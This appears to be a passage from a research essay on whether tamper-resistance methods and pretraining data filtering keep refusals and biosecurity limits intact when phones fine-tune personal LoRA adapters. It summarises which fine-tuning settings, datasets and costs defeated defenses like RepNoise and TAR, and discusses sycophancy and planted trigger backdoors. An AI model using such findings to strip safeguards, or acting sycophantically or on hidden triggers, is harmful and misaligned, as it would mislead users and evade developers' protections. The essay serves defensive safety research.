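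An earlier version of this text contained a good deal of biology, and if the copy used for the attack still had some of it, the recovery is less surprising. The run was also much heavier than anything a phone would do, because it changed every weight and used 64,000 examples, while the longest history in the phone study has 987 records. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the same kind of model on economics at a tenth of the learning rate, its biosecurity score rose by only two points. TAR's protection seems to survive gentle training on harmless text but fail under stronger training. Qi and colleagues didn't repeat the harmless run with LoRA, the method a phone would use.

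An owner who restores weapons knowledge by accident is unlikely to use it, so for personal adapters the result matters mainly as further evidence that the knowledge was still in the model.

### How often ordinary adapters lose refusals

It would help to know how often personal adapters weaken refusals when the base model hasn't been hardened, but research on these adapters has mostly studied other things. Sui and colleagues, for example, report twelve measures of how well their system predicts a user's tags, ratings and writing, none of which concerns refusals.

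The nearest evidence comes from adapters trained on a single ordinary task. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that standard LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially weakened the safety of two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful data did. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, by contrast, had to add harmful examples to their training data because harmless training didn't consistently damage refusals. Both papers promote a method for protecting refusals, so neither group of researchers had a reason to play down the problem. The effect most likely varies with the model and the data, which makes it hard to predict for a developer who can see the model but not the data.

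Ordinary data can damage a model's handling of private information as well as its refusals. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes models that lost the ability to judge when to share personal details after fine-tuning on harmless data, such as emotional-support conversations. The fine-tuned model included private facts stored in its memory where they were out of place and the original model had withheld them. A personal adapter might train on such conversations, and a test that counts only harmful answers would miss the change.

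Personalization can also weaken safety without any training. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tested assistants that store notes about their users without changing the model's weights. In most categories of harm, attacks succeeded more often against these assistants than against the same models without memory, even though the stored notes were harmless. Systems that kept detailed records of past events did worst, and one that kept more abstract notes did best. Some of the risk may therefore come from the information a model has about its user, and making the weights harder to change wouldn't obviously reduce that risk.

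### Where hardening helps

The best evidence for hardening against accidents comes from TamperBench. Hossain and colleagues attacked models and also trained them on 1,350 harmless passages from BookCorpus, a collection of books, once with LoRA and once by changing all the weights. For both the attacks and the harmless training, they searched for the most harmful settings.

After this training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct without any defense had an average harmfulness score of 0.35. A version hardened with CRL (contrastive representation learning) averaged 0.26, about a quarter less. CRL trains a model to represent different harmful prompts in nearly the same way, so it can't tell them apart well enough to answer in detail. The hardened model did about as well as the original on general knowledge.

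CRL did not help against malicious training, where both models averaged 0.85. Its designers built it to withstand hostile prompts and disturbed activations, so its benefit after harmless training was a side effect. RSN-Tune is a defense meant specifically for harmless fine-tuning. It finds the parts of the network that respond to harmful requests, excludes those that general tasks also use, and trains the remaining parts to produce refusals. Hossain and colleagues tested both their own version and the designers' code, and found no sign that either reduced harmfulness after harmless training.

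CRL would have ranked near the bottom if defenses were judged by their resistance to attackers, and RSN-Tune would have ranked near the top if they were judged by stated purpose, so a phone maker would have to test defenses directly on ordinary data. The figures of 0.35 and 0.26 come from the worst of 40 settings, and training on a phone with one moderate setting would probably do less damage. On the other hand, passages from books are only one kind of harmless text, and other kinds might do more damage.

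The weakened attack in the same study is closer to what happens when an owner accidentally trains on data that includes some harmful examples. Its 64 steps, at 16 examples each, use about 1,000 examples, about 20 of them harmful. The tuned version of Booster kept harmfulness to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. The Qwen result would be good enough to be useful on a phone, but the Llama result would leave many owners with an unsafe model. A developer couldn't have predicted the result on one model from the result on the other.

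### Which failures remain on a phone

If a phone maker fixes the training program, adapter rank and learning rate so that owners can't change them, some of the failures found in tests no longer matter. The last column of this table is inference, because the tests didn't use such a phone.

| Failure | What the tests found | Does it remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Order of examples | New random seeds defeated RepNoise and TAR | Yes |
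| Unfamiliar harmful data | RepNoise failed on harmful questions from another source | Yes |
| Harmless data | 100 examples largely undid RepNoise | Yes |
| LoRA | Training an adapter largely undid TAR | Yes |
| Accumulated steps | Harmfulness rose in all 72 long runs | Yes, if the adapter carries over |
| Learning-rate schedule | A longer warm-up defeated TAR | No |
| Higher learning rate | RepNoise and TAR failed above the lowest rate | No |
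| Different training program | Standard software made attacks more reliable | No |
| Prompt format | The first TAR model revealed more in conversation format | No |
| Direct editing of weights | Rescaling or added layers can undo protection | No |

If the answer is no, the developer can test the one version it ships, but that version isn't necessarily safe. If the phone's schedule includes a long warm-up, TAR may fail on every phone, but the developer can find this out before release.

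LoRA is the most promising entry to work on, because a developer can add it to the simulated attacks. The seed is harder to address. Rosati and colleagues found that the seed used for hardening also matters. With one seed, RepNoise survived three passes through the harmful data, but with another it failed after one. A developer could harden the model several times and release the best version, but still couldn't control the order of each user's examples.

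Data is the largest remaining problem, because hardening that works well against data like the developer's can be nearly useless against data that differs only slightly. Rosati and colleagues showed this in an experiment that kept the attack's training settings the same. They hardened a model on BeaverTails and attacked it with 100 harmful examples from the same collection, which left harmfulness at 0.06. When they attacked it with 100 examples based on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful questions, harmfulness reached 0.74. It fell to 0.01 after they added 230 other HEx-PHI examples to the hardening data.

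This is a reason for a phone maker to collect realistic data from volunteers. Sui and colleagues found that users' adapters share much of their structure, which gives some hope that a modest number of volunteers would reveal much about other users' adapters. Directions learned from real users' adapters captured 14 to 21 percentage points more of the change in other people's adapters than directions from randomly mixed groups of the same size. But between a third and nearly half of the change lay outside the shared directions, and the damage to refusals could be in that part.

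A developer who controls the training program can add protections as well as fix the settings. In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) add a fixed safety module, calculated from safety data, to the adapter and choose a special starting point for the weights that the user trains. Lee and colleagues freeze some of the parameters during training. They found that this helps when harmful examples get into the data by accident, but they don't claim that it stops an attacker who can choose how much of the data is harmful. Protections like these can run on the phone without exposing anyone's history. They suit ordinary owners, who have no wish to switch them off, but are weak against attackers who do.

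### Adding up the nights

An adapter that keeps its weights from one night to the next accumulates training. Zloczower and colleagues saw harmfulness rise for every defense they tested in runs of 3,375 steps. At 50 steps a night, an adapter would pass that length in 68 nights, well within the time people usually keep a phone.

The comparison is alarming mainly because it counts steps rather than examples. The model in those runs was trained on 27,000 examples, counting repeats, and all of them were harmful. A phone that uses one record per step would need 540 nights to train on as many, and training on film tags is unlikely to have the same effect as training on harmful examples.

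How far the weights move also depends on whether the nights pull in the same direction. Suppose that each night's training moves them by a distance d. After n nights, the total distance is

n·d if every night pulls the same way
about √n·d if the directions are unrelated

After 68 nights, the adapter would be 68d from its starting point in the first case and about 8d in the second. If hardening protected the model up to a distance of 10d, an invented figure, the adapter would leave the protected region on the 11th night in the first case and after about 100 nights in the second. People's habits are fairly stable, which suggests the first case is closer, but training slows down once an adapter fits its owner well.

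Starting from a blank adapter each time prevents this, at the cost of retraining on the whole history. A phone maker could instead limit the size of the adapter's change to the weights:

‖sBA‖ ≤ ρ

where ρ is the largest change the developer allows. The limit holds after any number of nights and gives the developer a definite region to test, although the region still contains far too many directions to try them all. Set too low, it would also prevent the adapter from learning much about its owner.

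Zloczower and colleagues cite useful advice from research on adversarial attacks, which is to double the length of an attack and check that it doesn't succeed more often. A developer could run the same check with simulated owners by comparing refusals after training on 68 nights of ordinary data and after 136. If refusals are weaker after 136 nights, the phone needs one of these limits.

### What every owner pays

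Hardening changes the base model for everyone, so its side effects matter even to people whose adapters would never have gone wrong. Qi and colleagues tested TAR's biosecurity model on a wider range of tasks than TAR's designers had. The table gives their results as percentages.

| Test | Original model | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
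| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 20.4 | 4.2 |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 18.8 |

The drop in general knowledge is close to what TAR's designers reported, but the drop in school mathematics is far larger than that figure would suggest, probably because the tests work differently. MMLU only compares the probabilities the model gives to four answer letters, while GSM8K requires it to write out a solution, and the hardened model's text was often nonsense. Qi and colleagues even used the better of two prompt formats for each model. With the worse one, TAR scored 0.1% on GSM8K.

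Answer format also explains part of the TAR model's low score on the harder knowledge test that Hossain and colleagues used. When they graded the answers by meaning, the score rose from 18% to 24%, still far below the original model's score of about 45%.

The damage was especially clear in biology. Qi and colleagues asked the hardened model 100 basic biology questions unrelated to weapons, such as "What is microbiology?", and it often replied with fragments of code and words from several languages. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is high when another language model finds a text hard to predict. In the conversation format with its usual opening marker, perplexity was 6 for the original model and 59 for the hardened one. A microbiology student would find a phone running this model useless for her coursework even before it trained on her notes.

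The last two rows of the table may weaken the case for hardening the most. Of the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, the original model complied with about 14 and the hardened model with about 62. TAR made the model worse at refusing general harmful requests, possibly by undoing some of its earlier safety training. Loss of refusals is the main accidental risk of a personal adapter, and here hardening caused some of that loss before anyone trained an adapter.

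TAR is an extreme case, and RepNoise and CRL lower scores on knowledge tests far less. Tuning a defense can also reduce the loss. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Booster lowered the score on the harder knowledge test by 14 percentage points before Hossain and colleagues tuned it, and by 8 afterward. That is still a large loss for a model that starts at about 45, and a phone maker would have to justify it to millions of owners who only want harmless features such as film tagging.

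## Which harms a hardened model can rule out

RepNoise and TAR both need examples of harm before release, so the developer has to decide by then which harms to prevent. A personal adapter may go wrong in a way that those examples don't cover.

An adapter could give the model hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a virus more contagious, or weaken its refusals. It could also change how the model treats the adapter's owner, for instance by making it flatter them, agree with their false beliefs or obey a hidden trigger that someone planted in the owner's data. How well hardening and inspection are each likely to work depends on the harm.

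| Target | Tests of hardening | What inspection could see |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge | Many, with the best results from filtering the training data | Most of it, with well-designed exam questions |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Many, with mostly poor results under attack and a few good ones against accidents | A clear loss, with a few hundred harmful prompts |
| Flattery and false beliefs | Not measured in the main tests of RepNoise and TAR | General flattery, but probably not one owner's false beliefs |
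| Planted backdoors | Not measured in the main tests of RepNoise and TAR | Many of them, at least in adapters made for experiments |

### Filtering the training data

Hardening has worked best against hazardous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues deleted the text containing this knowledge from the training data and trained new models from scratch, instead of trying to remove the knowledge from a finished model.

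To find this text among hundreds of millions of documents, the researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects close to bioweapons. A program then searched the training data for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them, more than 90% of the total. The strong filter deleted the rest, which made up 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version had a small classifier review the flagged documents from the final stage, which reduced the share removed there to about 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

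Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the WMDP biosecurity questions, but found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% expected from guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a stricter test that gives the model each option separately and compares the probabilities it assigns to them. On this test, the filtered models did no better than chance. An inspector who used the original questions could easily overestimate a model's biosecurity knowledge.

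The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, whereas TAR's biosecurity model lost some general ability. But the filtered models were research models without chat training, and were weaker than other open models of their size. Filtering also has to happen before the main training, so a phone maker that builds on somebody else's finished model can't add it.

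### What the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 documents that had supplied the key terms. Each attack went through the documents twice, or 305 million tokens in total. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best defenses added after training. Two of the four attack runs used LoRA, the method that defeated TAR, but the published curves average all four runs, so they may not show a difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

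Another of their tests is more relevant to personal adapters. Training the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia articles instead of the biology documents didn't raise their biosecurity scores. The same articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a defense added after training that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. An ordinary owner's data resembles Wikipedia far more than virology papers, so the filtered models' result is good evidence that a personal adapter won't restore hazardous knowledge to a filtered model.

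Filtering doesn't help when somebody supplies the knowledge in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

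A phone assistant that searches the web or reads its owner's files constantly receives text in this way. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for dangerous text can also read it without the model, so the model adds little. This argument is less convincing if the person needs the model to explain the text. Either way, the problem comes from the assistant's access to documents, so inspecting the adapter wouldn't reveal it.

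### The price of an attack

Resisting 10,000 steps is impressive compared with other defenses, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the extra steps cost an attacker little. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, interpret this as the total for all four runs and estimate that one run costs about $50. The earlier estimate of roughly $200 may come from counting the 17 hours as a single run, which would cost $170 at the same price of $5 per processor-hour. Many individuals could afford either amount.

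The better argument for filtering is that the attacker also needs data. Producing the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and they cover only subjects related to weapons. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good attack data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts, but they say nobody understands how much effort an effective dataset takes. In some fields the data is free. Maiwald and colleagues, for example, point out that most of the protein sequences an attacker would need are already public.

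The cause of the resistance is also in some doubt. In a short re-test by Rosati and colleagues, the filtered model lost its advantage after a change to its weights that did not affect its answers, though they limit this conclusion to those runs.

These objections concern attackers. An owner whose phone trains on messages and film ratings won't spend $50 on virology by accident.

### Whether larger models are harder to retrain

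A larger model takes more compute to train per token, but it also learns more from each token. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, and the answer depends partly on how researchers count.

Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models, which learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences. They then measured how much computation it took to restore the lost performance. The amount rose steeply with model size. It was about 0.3 to 0.4 exaFLOPs at 150 million weights, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million, and 14 to 24 at three billion (one exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). Even so, restoring the largest model cost less than $80.

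Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual medical tokens from the training text. At 1.8 billion weights, the resulting model was as bad at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents instead was equivalent to reducing computation by a factor of only about 30. Filtering did more damage to medical ability as the models grew, but the larger models needed a smaller share of their original training budget to recover that ability.

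These two results sound contradictory, but a third experiment suggests how both could be true. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also removed medical documents and counted the tokens of medical text needed to catch up with an unfiltered model. A model with 113 million weights needed 130,000 tokens, and one with 1,030 million needed 100,000. The computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens:

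113 million × 130,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹³
1,030 million × 100,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁴

The larger model needed fewer tokens but about seven times as much computation. Its original training had also been far longer, so the tokens needed, measured as a share of that training, fell by a factor of about twelve. Computation is the most useful of the three measures because it is what an attacker pays for.

Glarou and Jaggi then added active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they trained the model for one step to be worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. This raised the number of tokens needed from 100,000 to 2.09 million for the largest model, with little effect on general text. The benefit grew with model size, from needing 3 times as many tokens as with filtering alone to needing 20 times as many. But 2.09 million tokens is less than 1% of what the attack in *Deep Ignorance*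 used.

None of these comparisons included a language model with two billion weights or more, and *Deep Ignorance* tested only one size. These results therefore don't show whether filtering will protect the largest open models.

### Why filtering doesn't protect refusals

Hazardous knowledge is harder to add to a model that never learned it than to recover from a model trained to hide it. Suppose a model knows 1,000 hazardous facts and safety training has taught it not to reveal them. Training on a few examples of compliance can undo this and make all 1,000 facts available. If the model never learned the facts, ten examples teach it ten facts and perhaps a few more that it can infer. The attacker has to supply the rest in the training data, and an owner's film tags contain none of these facts.

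Models can sometimes infer more than this example suggests, and harmless training can restore part of an ability that filtering took away. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model to predict the effects of mutations, using only non-viral proteins. Its predictions for viral proteins improved too, closing 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model on one set of tests and 33% on another. Predicting mutations is a general skill, which probably transfers more easily than isolated facts do.

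Refusals are different because complying with a harmful request often takes no rare knowledge. A model that can write a polite letter to a neighbor can also write a threatening one. It follows harmful instructions with the same abilities it uses for harmless ones, so a developer can't remove only the harmful use by deleting training documents.

O'Brien and colleagues found some evidence for this distinction. They tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text. These models didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing several examples of bad behavior also got past their safeguards. In earlier studies, this kind of filtering had sometimes made models easier to trick. One hypothesis is that a model has to understand bad behavior to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this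 applies to tendencies such as toxicity and compliance, but not to precise scientific knowledge.

Filtering can also make refusals harder or easier to teach. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suspect that a model without medical tokens learns to refuse when the words are unfamiliar. A request for a threatening letter contains no unfamiliar words, so filtering tokens wouldn't help a model learn to refuse it.

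A developer who filters the training data could stop worrying that ordinary adapters will teach the model weapons knowledge, but would still have to worry that they will remove its refusals.

### Whether protection carries over to unlisted harms

A developer might hope that hardening a model against listed harms also protects it against similar, unlisted ones. Rosati and colleagues tested this for RepNoise by leaving five kinds of harm out of the hardening data: crime, privacy violations, toxic language, violence and sexually explicit content. They then attacked the model with 1,000 examples of each kind. The hardened model's harmfulness score never exceeded 0.14, compared with 0.40 to 0.81 for the undefended model.

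This result is encouraging, but all of the examples came from BeaverTails. Its questions share a source, and a single language model wrote the answers, so even the withheld categories resemble the rest in style. As described earlier, the protection failed against HEx-PHI. That set covers many of the same subjects, but its questions differ in source and format, and a few of its categories, such as malware, are new.

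The protection also carried over poorly between harmful answers and toxic text. The table gives the scores after attacks at three learning rates.

| Hardened on | Attacked with | 0.00003 | 0.00006 | 0.00008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Toxic text | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Toxic text | Toxic text | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| BeaverTails | Toxic text | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Nothing | BeaverTails | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
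| BeaverTails | BeaverTails | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Toxic text | BeaverTails | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

Hardening a model on toxic text protected it well against fine-tuning on BeaverTails at the lowest learning rate, but much less at the higher ones. Hardening on BeaverTails gave almost no protection against fine-tuning on toxic text, and at the lowest learning rate it made the attack more successful. Rosati and colleagues conclude that developers need hardening data from every domain of harm they want to protect against.

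Hardening against one harm can also make another worse. The improved version of TAR's biosecurity hardening raised compliance with HEx-PHI requests from 4.3% to 18.8%. Qi and colleagues found that the first released version did worse still, answering 29.9% of these requests and 58.3% of those in SORRY-Bench. Both versions had the same purpose and did about equally well on the standard biosecurity test, so a developer couldn't have seen the difference from that test. Developers have to check every hardened release for harms that the hardening wasn't meant to affect.

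### Flattery, false beliefs and backdoors

A personal adapter can do harm without revealing anything dangerous or answering a request it should refuse. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) describe recent work in which training models to be warmer made them less reliable on facts and more sycophantic. Cheung and Yang found that this training also made models easier to jailbreak. If a phone trains its adapter on the replies its owner liked best, the effect could be the same, because people tend to like warm replies.

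Cheung and Yang reduced the damage by changing the training data. They rewrote the users' messages to be less agreeable and paired them with warm replies that calm the situation. The resulting models stayed warm but gave fewer harmful answers than models with ordinary warmth training. A phone maker can't rewrite its customers' messages, but its software could add prepared conversations like these to each owner's training data.

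*Shifting the Gradient* (2026), a study of how defensive training methods protect a model's integrity, includes sycophancy among its test traits, alongside harmless ones such as optimism. RepNoise and TAR were designed for other purposes. The closest measure to sycophancy in the tests of their models is TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. RepNoise barely changed the score, from 0.38 to 0.37, while Qi and colleagues measured a drop from 44.2% to 31.6% with TAR. Neither result shows how truthful the model would be after an owner trained it.

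An inspector could test for general flattery by suggesting wrong answers to a few hundred factual questions and counting how often the model agrees, with and without the adapter. False beliefs about the owner's own life are much harder to test. Hardening and standard inspection both judge an answer by a score of the form

harm(request, answer)

but here the score would have to be

harm(request, answer, facts about the owner)

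If someone asks whether their colleagues are talking about them, "yes, probably" may be a fair answer for one person and may feed a delusion in another. A developer therefore can't list that answer as harmful. An inspection program on the phone could read the owner's history, but the history contains what the owner believes, which may not be true.

Hardening might help against a planted backdoor if the hidden behavior is on the developer's list. Suppose someone sends the owner messages designed to train the model to answer questions about weapons whenever a certain phrase appears. Training on those messages is harmful training, which a hardened model might resist. But the hidden behavior could equally be recommending one company's products, and then every training example would look harmless.

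Inspection has an advantage here because the weight tests described earlier check the adapter for an unusual pattern, whatever the backdoor makes the model do. But nobody knows how many adapters of ordinary owners with unusual habits those tests would also flag.
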